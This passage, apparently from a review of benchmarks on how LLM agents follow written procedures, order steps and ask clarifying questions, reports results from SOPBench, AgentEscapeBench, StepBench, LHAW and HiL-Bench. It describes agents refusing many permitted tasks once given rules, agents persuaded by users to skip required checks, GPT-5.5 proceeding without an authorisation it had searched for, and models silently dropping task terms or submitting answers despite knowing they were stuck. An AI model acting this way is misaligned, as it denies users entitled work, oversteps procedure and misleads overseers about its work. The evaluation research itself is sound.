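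The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 in two simple harnesses. The function-calling agent requests tools directly, for up to ten rounds. The ReAct agent writes out its reasoning before each tool call, for up to fifteen rounds. The table gives the average TSR across all procedures.

| Model | Function calling | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 68.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 66.4% | 69.4% |
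| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 55.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 62.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 48.4% |

Nandi and colleagues stress that newer models were not always better. With the ReAct agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus scored below their predecessors in the Claude 4 family. The differences nearly vanished with function calling, so the lower scores may reflect how the newer models suited the ReAct harness more than their ability to follow procedures.

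The averages also hide large differences between procedures. Claude 4 Opus got 97% of aircraft inspections right with ReAct and 45% with function calling, but it did better with function calling on detecting faked web traffic (79%, compared with 60% for ReAct). The best result for any combination of model and agent was 100% on patient intake but only 58% on vetting business customers.

Branching alone does not explain which procedures were hard. Claude 4 Opus scored between 95% and 98% on both the 28-step referral procedure and a simpler version with three outcomes, although the 28-step version took it a third to a half longer. The longest document, for annotating driving videos, has only two decision points, yet no combination exceeded 58% on it. Its length may not be the cause either, because it also comes with 26 tools, of which the agent needs six. Removing the other twenty raised Claude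 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 20.8% to 37%.

### Following a procedure in conversation

A customer-service agent must also work out which part of the procedure the conversation has reached. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark from Amazon, tested this with 55 documents of if-then rules nested up to four levels deep. At 6,953 points in customer conversations, each model had to pick the rule that applied and the next action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of six models, found the right rule 83% of the time but got both right only 39% of the time. The 39% may somewhat understate its performance, since the test accepts only the next action recorded in the original conversation, even where another would have been allowed.

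### Does it help to have the steps written out?

To measure the effect of a written procedure, researchers have to change the instructions and keep the work the same. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) does this with two versions of each of 341 workflows on ServiceNow, a platform that many large companies use for internal requests. In one version of an expenses task, the agent is told to open the list of expenses, filter it for a given code and delete all but one of the duplicates. In the other, the agent gets only a ticket and must find the rules in an article in the company's knowledge base.

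Fifteen people with half an hour's training completed 93.9% of a sample of tasks in both versions. GPT-4o completed seven of 235 tasks (3.0%) with the steps supplied and none without them. With so few successes, we can learn very little from the comparison about the value of the instructions. GPT-4o mostly failed for reasons other than a lack of instructions. Boisvert and colleagues saw agents click on buttons that did not exist and repeat actions that had no effect. Newer models can do far more of this work. Wizwand's ranking *Enterprise Interface Task Completion on WorkArena++ L2* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 41.6% in April 2026, though it covers only the version with the steps supplied.

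*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which also has two versions of every task, provides better evidence that detailed instructions help. Agents were generally more accurate when the brief specified the source, the method and the form of the result. But instructions cannot make up for a missing skill. In an experiment in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an agent that was stuck navigating files got no further when given a human's workflow to follow, probably because it already knew the steps but could not carry them out.

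Written steps can also be wrong. In *ResiliBench*, Ao, Min and colleagues (2026) generated 5,040 tasks from 30 simulated tools that failed at random, with a base success rate of 80%. They calculated the workflow most likely to succeed for each task, then damaged these workflows in seven ways, for example by reordering or omitting steps, naming the wrong tool, or letting the instructions drift from their intended meaning. On average, models succeeded on 62.1% of tasks with the best workflow, 54.3% with a damaged one and 51.4% with none, so even a flawed procedure was slightly better than no procedure.

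That average hides opposite results for individual models. GPT-4o-mini fell only from 67.7% to 62.2% when the workflow was flawed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%, far below the 54.3% it scored with no workflow. The more advanced models handled steps in the wrong order and incorrect parameters, but not instructions whose meaning had changed. *Beyond Blind Following* (2026) similarly found serious failures when agents received incomplete, outdated or mismatched guidance in simulated navigation, cooking and games. Depending on the model, an agent may therefore do worse work with an out-of-date SOP than with none.

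## Do agents carry out steps in the required order?

Agents mostly follow the required order when a procedure has few dependencies, but they break it more often as the number of dependencies grows. When there are many written rules, some agents also refuse work that the rules allow.

### Checking a trace against a dependency graph

A trace respects a dependency graph if every step in it comes after all of that step's prerequisites. A program can test this one arrow at a time. Let t(v) be the position in the trace at which step v first succeeds. For each arrow u → v, the rule is:

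if v occurs, then u also occurs, and t(u) < t(v).

The payroll request has nine arrows, so the program makes nine comparisons. It doesn't need a list of the valid orders, which could be very long for a graph that constrains the order less. If an agent runs two steps at the same time, each prerequisite must still finish before the step that needs it begins. In their survey of tool use, Xu and colleagues point out that treating work as a single sequence rules out running steps in parallel, even when they are independent.

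Here are three possible runs of the payroll request, using the step numbers from the bank's procedure.

| Run | Order of steps | Broken arrow | Final records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | none | correct |
| Early grant | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 6 → 7 | correct |
| Lucky | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 → 5 | correct |

In the valid run, the agent obtains the business reason before looking up the employee's role, which the graph allows. In the second run, the agent grants the access on Monday and asks the manager for approval afterwards. The manager agrees on Tuesday, so the final records are correct except for the times of the entries. But the employee could open the payroll system for a day without approval, and if the manager had refused, the agent would have had to revoke the access.

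In the lucky run, the agent never looks up the employee's role. Her role happens to be on the policy list, so granting access is correct. Comparing the final records can't reveal the skipped lookup, because a lookup doesn't change them. The same agent would have granted access to an employee whose role was not on the list.

The graph test checks only the order of steps. An agent that asks the manager, receives a refusal, records it and grants the access anyway still passes, as does an agent that does nothing. A usable benchmark therefore also has to check whether each action was permitted and whether the agent finished the work.

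### How SOPBench combines three tests

The UC Santa Barbara team's SOPBench does all of this with programs. In March 2025, when it was called AgentOrca, it had 663 tasks in five domains. The revised version of June 2025 had over 900 tasks in seven customer-service domains and 167 tools.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's actions into service actions and verification actions. A service action is what the user came for, such as a bank transfer or a vehicle renewal. A verification action checks a condition that must hold first, such as whether the user has given the right password. The conditions combine in four ways, as these examples from a vehicle licensing office show.

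| Type | What the agent must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One condition | Before renewing a vehicle, check that it has valid insurance |
| And | Several conditions, all true | Before booking a driving test, check that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test |
| Or | At least one of several conditions | To identify a user, accept the account password or the social security number |
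| Chain | Several conditions, in a set order | Before renewing insurance, check that the user has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle is insured |

These types can be nested inside one another, and a verification action can have prerequisites of its own. Whether the agent may perform a service action a then depends on

r(a) = φ(r₁, r₂, …, r_M),

where each r on the right is 1 if that condition holds and 0 if it does not, and φ is the way they combine. For an "and", φ returns 1 only if every r is 1. For an "or", a single 1 is enough. The "or" type is a complication for a plain dependency graph, in which every arrow is compulsory: a test that demanded both the password and the social security number would fail agents that did nothing wrong.

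Li and colleagues wrote the rules and tools by hand, then had language models generate the user's details and the database for each case. They varied which conditions held from case to case, so an agent can't do well by always agreeing or always refusing. A driving-test booking, for example, depends on the user's age, eligibility for the test and choice of time slot. The agent should book the test if all three conditions hold, but refuse a similar-looking request if the slot is invalid.

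Each case involves two parallel systems with the same tools and the same starting database. In the prompt system, the agent reads the rules in ordinary prose, and nothing stops it from breaking them. In the program system, code checks the conditions before it lets any action through. A company could use code like this to block early actions in live work, but a benchmark that did so would no longer show whether the agent keeps the order by itself. Li and colleagues use the program system only as the source of correct answers, for three tests:

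1. **Permission.** Whenever the agent calls a service action, the program system works out whether its conditions hold. If they don't, the call is a violation.
2. **Database match.** The agent's final database must equal the one that the program system produces.
3. **Graph of prerequisites.** The trace must contain every required verification before the service action that depends on it.

A run passes only if it passes all three tests. Suppose a 30-year-old who meets every condition asks for a driving test, and the agent books it without checking anything. The booking was allowed and the database is correct, so the run passes the first two tests, but it fails the third. Li and colleagues added the third test to catch agents that reach the right decision by guessing.

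In the 2025 tests of eighteen models, reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best. Other strong models passed 30% to 50% of the tasks, and small ones did much worse. Users could also easily get agents to ignore the rules. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do today, but researchers still use the test design to study how agents fail.

### Refusing what the rules allow

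An agent can fail by doing forbidden tasks or by refusing permitted ones, and a combined pass rate doesn't distinguish between them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates the two on SOPBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks from each of the seven domains. It reports success, the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety, the share of forbidden tasks it correctly blocks.

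Without the rules, the agent blocked 32% of the forbidden tasks. With the rules in its prompt, it blocked 94% but completed only 64% of the permitted tasks. When a second language model was added to judge each call against the rules, the agent blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones. Once the agent had the rules, its main problem was refusing too often.

Tasks had between 1 and 17 constraints, and success on permitted tasks fell from 87% for those with the fewest to 18% for those with the most. Part of this drop may come from errors adding up across conditions. If an agent wrongly judges a condition unmet one time in ten, and a task requires every condition to hold, it will go ahead with 90% of permitted tasks that have one condition but only 35% of those that have ten. The same mistakes do no harm on forbidden tasks, where refusing is correct whatever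 the reason. That would explain how an agent can correctly refuse most forbidden tasks in a complicated procedure but complete few of the permitted ones.

This is one older model, and newer ones may evaluate conditions more accurately. But if an ordering score counts only violations, an agent can score better by doing less, as it can with lists of forbidden actions.

### When nobody states the order

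In *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to work out the prerequisites, whereas in SOPBench it can read them. The benchmark, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, consists of 270 escape-room puzzles, each a dependency graph of tools and items. For example, a decryption tool might need a key from a second tool, which needs a text hidden in an unopened box. The tools are real functions, including encryption, file searches and route finding.

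A program builds each puzzle backwards. It picks the final tool and adds tools or items that can supply its inputs. It then does the same for the new tools until the graph has the intended number of nodes, between 5 and 25, which is the difficulty level. A language model invents the starting values, and the program runs the graph forwards to obtain the one correct answer. Finally, a language model writes a story for each node that reveals part of the graph's structure.

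The agent can inspect things or call a tool. If a call fails, the agent learns which inputs were wrong or that something is missing. Opening some items reveals new tools. The run succeeds only if the agent submits the correct final value.

Guo and colleagues tested sixteen models and gave each puzzle to one person for a single attempt under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the humans and some of the models solved.

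| Solver | 5 nodes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 31.7 | – |
| MiniMax-M2 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 28.3 | 5.0 | – |

Scores on the easy puzzles are a poor predictor of scores on the hard ones. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 both beat Claude Opus 4.6 at five nodes but were well behind it at twenty. Only three models attempted the 25-node level, which has 30 puzzles. The gap there between the humans and Claude Opus 4.6 is six puzzles, so it is a rough estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 36 of 60 puzzles solved at twenty nodes to 4 of 30 at 25, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

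Guo and colleagues examined the traces to find the causes. One of their measures is close to the graph test above, expressed as a rate. It is the share of calls to dependent tools that the agent made before resolving all the nodes those tools depend on. At five nodes, this share was below 9% for most models. At twenty, it was 17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

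A related measure is how often an agent passes on the result of an earlier tool call when a later one needs it. At five nodes, most models did so in 77% to 90% of such calls. At twenty nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 48%, while weaker models fell below 20% and mostly guessed or used a result from the wrong place. Guo and colleagues found that this measure tracked the overall ranking more closely than any other.

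Agents could often do the individual steps. At 25 nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 74% of the nodes on average but solved only 13% of the puzzles. Guo and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is carrying results along a long chain. Some failures, however, had more to do with how agents filled in calls than with the order of the calls. On five-node puzzles, GPT-5 left out a required input about three times per puzzle and solved only 57% of them.

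Extended reasoning did not help in the one close comparison available. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 59.6% over the first four levels, against 63.8% for its ordinary chat model. Reasoning models did best in SOPBench, possibly because reasoning helps more when the agent can read all the rules at the start than when it has to learn them from what the tools return, though two models from one company are weak evidence for this.

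In AgentEscapeBench's puzzles, a call made too soon fails, and the error message shows which inputs were right, so trying a tool early can be a sensible, if wasteful, way to explore. Claude Opus 4.6 made 101 calls on a typical 20-node puzzle and GPT-5.4 made 214, when about 37 would have been enough. A tool that grants payroll access, by contrast, would work even if the approval were missing. AgentEscapeBench therefore measures how well agents discover an order and carry results from one step to the next, not how often they would skip a prerequisite they had read and could ignore.

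### Knowing the order without doing the work

Testing whether a model knows the correct order of steps, without giving it tools, can help narrow down the cause of an ordering failure. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 6,885 everyday procedures from the how-to website wikiHow, on subjects from baking to computer settings. The model answers questions about the written steps without carrying them out.

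In the reordering task, the model receives all the steps of a procedure in shuffled order and has to restore the original sequence. Because the steps are given, the task tests only knowledge of order. In the missing-step task, a gap marks where one step has been removed, and the model chooses among four candidates, so guessing would score 25%. The three wrong candidates come from other procedures. One closely resembles the right step, another fits the general subject, and the last comes from a different subject.

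The models also wrote complete plans when given only the goal. A smaller language model, trained on GPT-5's verdicts, judged whether each plan contained an error serious enough to prevent success. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 82.5% of a sample. The table gives results, in per cent, for seven of the fourteen configurations.

| Model | Reordering | Missing step | Valid full plans |
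|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.0 | 73.6 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (least random setting) | 58.7 | 78.2 | 84.5 |
| Command A | 44.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.3 | 24.9 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 35.2 | 28.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 26.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.0 | 28.2 | 11.2 |

Reordering steps looks like the hardest task for the best models, and it gets harder with length. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the correct order in 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. This gap overstates how much worse the model does on long procedures, because random guessing would get half of the two-step procedures right but only one in 362,880 nine-step procedures. The model's wrong answers on long procedures were also usually close to the correct order. On a scale where 100 means an identical sequence, its average was 76.6.

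A bigger problem is that StepBench accepts only one order. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a different order can be just as valid when some steps are interchangeable. A model that knew the payroll procedure perfectly would still fail half the time if it picked at random between the two valid orders. The reference orders are also imperfect. GPT-4.1 edited the wikiHow steps and sometimes rearranged them, and when people reviewed 200 of the resulting procedures, a majority judged 81.5% correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 63.0% is therefore probably well below the share of procedures it could put into a workable order. Its score of 92.1% on full plans, where the judge accepts harmless differences in order, also suggests this.

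Even so, reordering scores predict quite well which models write good plans. When Rahmani and colleagues ranked the fourteen configurations by each task, the reordering ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by full-plan validity, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation for the missing-step task was 0.85. A program can mark both tasks without a judge, so a developer could use them to compare models cheaply.

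This does not show that skill at ordering produces good plans, because more capable models tend to do better at everything. All five of the benchmark's short tasks had correlations of at least 0.85. Some models also don't fit the pattern. Qwen3 4B was slightly better at reordering than its Instruct version, yet wrote valid plans far less often. Command A and Qwen3 14B were almost level on both reordering and plans, but Command A scored 59% on missing steps while Qwen3 14B did no better than guessing, so ordering steps and noticing missing ones appear to be partly separate skills.

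The models may also have done better because they had memorised the articles. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, after nearly all the models had been released. With the mix of subjects and lengths held constant, missing-step accuracy barely changed, but reordering accuracy fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points and full-plan validity by 16.2. The two sets differ in other ways, so these drops don't prove that the models had memorised the older procedures. But they are a reason to be cautious about the claim that memory played little part, at least for ordering.

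A workplace procedure differs from all of these because its order often can't be derived from general knowledge. Flour obviously has to go into a bowl before it can be mixed. But the bank chose whether a manager approves before or after the agent looks up an employee's role, so the agent has to read the procedure to know the order.

### Three explanations for an early grant

An ordering score doesn't distinguish between different causes of the same error. Suppose an agent grants payroll access before the approval is on record. It may not have known that the approval had to come first. It may have known the rule but lost track of the work and wrongly believed the approval had arrived. Or it may have known both the rule and that the approval was missing, and granted access anyway, perhaps because the employee insisted.

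Giving an agent the rules is a good way to test whether its violations come from not knowing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 32% of forbidden SOPBench tasks without the rules and 94% with them. Nothing else changed, so most of its earlier violations must have come from not having the rules. The remaining 6% need another explanation. The model may have misread a rule or the records.

Errors caused by losing track of completed steps are harder to isolate. In AgentEscapeBench, agents make more early calls as the puzzle gets larger. They may be forgetting which nodes are solved or failing to infer the right order, and a larger graph makes both harder. Guo and colleagues describe the rise as a problem of managing state, but they also say that the measure combines the two. A cleaner experiment would give the agent an accurate list of completed steps before each call and check whether the early calls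 stop, which would show that memory was the problem.

Showing that an agent knowingly skipped a check requires either the trace or a comparison in which only the user's behaviour changes. SOPBench allows such a comparison because Li and colleagues also had users try to talk the agent out of the rules. If an agent follows a rule with a neutral user but breaks it when the user pushes, ignorance of the rule can't be the cause. The dismissal case in HANDBOOK.md offers similar evidence. In one trial, GPT-5.5 searched for the authorisation before going ahead without it, so it evidently knew to look for it.

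Many traces contain no such clue. In the lucky run of the payroll request, the agent never calls the lookup tool. It might have missed the rule, believed it had already done the lookup, or judged the step unnecessary, and the log of its messages and calls would not show which.

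## Do agents notice when information is missing?

Agents often fail to notice gaps in their instructions and guess instead of asking, although the best models of late 2026 do this much less than those of early 2026. The instructions may omit a fact, state it ambiguously, or contain contradictory statements. In each case the agent never had the fact, which is different from having it and losing it later in the run. The usual remedy is to ask for clarification.

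### Removing information from a working task

A simple way to create a gap is to delete something from a task's instructions. But the agent may be able to find the missing fact in a file or guess it, and sometimes the shortened instructions describe a different but complete task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method that the data company Scale AI published in February, checks for these problems by running agents on every altered task.

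The researchers start with tasks that agents can finish, or at least get halfway through, when the instructions are complete. A language model identifies information that could be removed and sorts it into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | A summary with no stated reader or length |
| Constraint | Rules, limits and methods | "Top customers" with no measure of "top" |
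| Input | Which file, system or version to use | "The latest dataset" with no location |
| Context | Background knowledge | A report for "the team" when there are several |

The model also rates how badly a wrong value would damage the task (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority for removal is

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

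The exact name of an output file has a priority of 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An input file that an agent could find by listing a folder has a guessability of 0.5, so its priority is at most 0.5.

The model then rewrites the instructions without the chosen piece. In one original task, the agent must make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, and the instructions include the exact colour code. In the altered version, the agent must change the header's background colour, but the instructions don't specify a colour.

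Agents then attempt each variant several times, and Pu and colleagues sort the variants by the results:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** the runs all succeed and end in the same state.
- **New task:** every run fails the original checks in the same way, and a model judge finds that the result satisfies the shortened instructions.

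They discard the new tasks. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed the instructions.

Thirteen tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, produced 233 variants: 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final collection has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Of these, 85 come from TheAgentCompany, 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software services, and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code.

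These labels depend on which agents ran the trials. GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

### How much asking helps

Pu and colleagues gave five models three attempts at each variant, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. The simulated user answered questions about the removed information and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement. The table gives average pass@3, the percentage of tasks a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

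| Source of tasks | Full instructions | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91 | 73 | 79 |

The size of the loss depends partly on the mix of variants. Half of the MCP-Atlas variants are outcome-critical, compared with 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro variants.

Agents recovered some of the loss when they could ask questions, but rarely all of it, partly because they often did not ask. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

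| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 often asked questions, which raised its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked far more questions. It gained 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet.

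Agents also asked questions poorly. A model judge found that the most common fault was packing several questions into one. It also found that agents did not ask about important things in 26% of the runs where they asked questions, and in 48% of such runs that failed.

Agents ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It also completed less of the work with the executive, where asking questions raised its score for partial progress by 16.7 points, compared with 25.6 points with the supervisor.

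### Rules that nobody stated

Missing information is more dangerous when the agent's work looks finished despite it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs. Their programs checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it followed the constraints.

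Gaps in the goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, and gaps in the context led agents to use the most computation. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73, which means that agents that did not know a rule usually broke it while still finishing the job.

In the versions with missing constraints, the programs still enforced rules that nobody had told the agent about, some of which it may have had no way to suspect. Failing to notice a gap is therefore not always a failure of judgement, and the result is more useful as a warning to people who write instructions than as a measure of agents' judgement. Huang and colleagues also estimated the effect of giving full information to every agent that asked a question. This would have rescued much of the unfinished work but left most of the rule violations, because only agents that asked would have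 benefited.

In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three categories. Pu and colleagues had found signs of the opposite. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase produced 173 outcome-critical variants, compared with 146 when the detail was deleted. They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions. Their comparison used one model and variants of 13 tasks, so the evidence from AM-Bench is stronger.

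### Gaps that appear during the work

Many gaps become visible only after the work has begun. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI project, tests agents on such gaps with 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. One query is for "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another is about northern California schools but names southern ones.

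Every blocker must have a single exact answer that the agent can neither find nor guess. Values that an experienced developer would assume, such as three retries, do not qualify. On each task, reference models must succeed no more than 5% of the time without asking questions, which shows that the agent cannot work around the blockers. At least one model must also succeed nearly 90% of the time when given all the answers, which shows that the blockers are the main obstacle.

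To check that the blockers emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

The agent asks questions through a tool. A second language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question", as it does to a vague request for more detail. Trinh and colleagues call the skill "selective escalation", but it is clarification, because the agent only asks for facts and doesn't hand over the work or a decision.

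### Precision and recall of questions

An agent that asked about everything would find every gap and be of little use. HiL-Bench therefore scores questions with two measures and combines them:

- precision = useful questions / questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved / gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the payroll request leaves out four facts: the business reason, whether the employee needs to edit records or only read them, which of two payrolls she means, and when the access should end. The agent asks five questions. Three obtain the reason, the level of access and the end date. The other two ask what her role is, which is in the directory, and how her week has been, which is irrelevant. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67%.

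| Questions asked | Useful | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 of 4 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| 40 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The agent that asks 40 questions has the lowest score, but only that agent could complete the request correctly, because the task needs all four facts. Ask-F1 measures how well an agent asks questions, so benchmarks have to report the success rate beside it.

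The April results below are percentages, with success again measured as pass@3.

| Model and task type | Success, full information | Success, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
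| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |

The success rates understate how often the agents noticed missing information. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only about 14% of its runs. Even so, recall on the software tasks was poor. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back on strong habits from general programming, whereas a gap in an unfamiliar company's data is easier to recognise.

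A reading of failed runs suggests that the models fail in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing. When the task was to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" without saying so and searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway.

### Progress since April

As of 5 December 2026, the top scores in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking were 79.7% for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.0% for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models in April, scores 38.3% in the ranking. It scored 24% in the paper, so the paper's figures are not directly comparable with the ranking's, but the best score within the ranking has still doubled. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so it is unclear how much newer models have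 benefited from seeing them in training.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents still struggle to tell which missing facts matter. In November, the researchers tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Each task left out some facts that would change the best plan and some similarly worded facts that would not. Agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones, so their questions only slightly favored the important ones. When information was missing, their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

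### Teaching agents to ask

Telling an agent to ask more questions can help, but the effect varies widely. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding harnesses in May. With tailored instructions and an extra question tool, the success rate rose from 7% to 53% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it did not ask. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code.

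Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They propose training models through rewards (reinforcement learning), with separate rewards for how to ask and when to ask. The first is based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The second rewards or penalises the model according to whether the request was ambiguous.

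Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that found a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each run, it also gained a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it improved in precision, recall and success on 30 unseen tasks of the same type. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software repairs, and training on software repairs improved its questions on database queries. Thirty tasks is a small test, but the transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of things to ask about database queries.

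The reward also determines how readily an agent should interrupt people with questions. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and a wasted question loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. A company whose staff are hard to reach would want a higher penalty.

### When the answer arrives late

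An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), using 84 of the LHAW variants. They removed the question tool and supplied the missing fact at a chosen point, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This let them measure the value of the answer separately from the agent's skill in asking for it.

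They set the timing by first running each model with full instructions and taking its average number of actions. If that was 20, a message at 30% arrived at the sixth action. They repeated this at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and also ran the agents with full information from the start and with none of the missing information. Their reasoning was that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself to work that depends on the missing fact:

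V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the fact. A wrong goal affects almost everything the agent does, so they expected answers about goals to lose value fastest. An input affects only the steps that use it.

The table gives pass@3 in per cent for the more informative groups.

| Tasks and missing information | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
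|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
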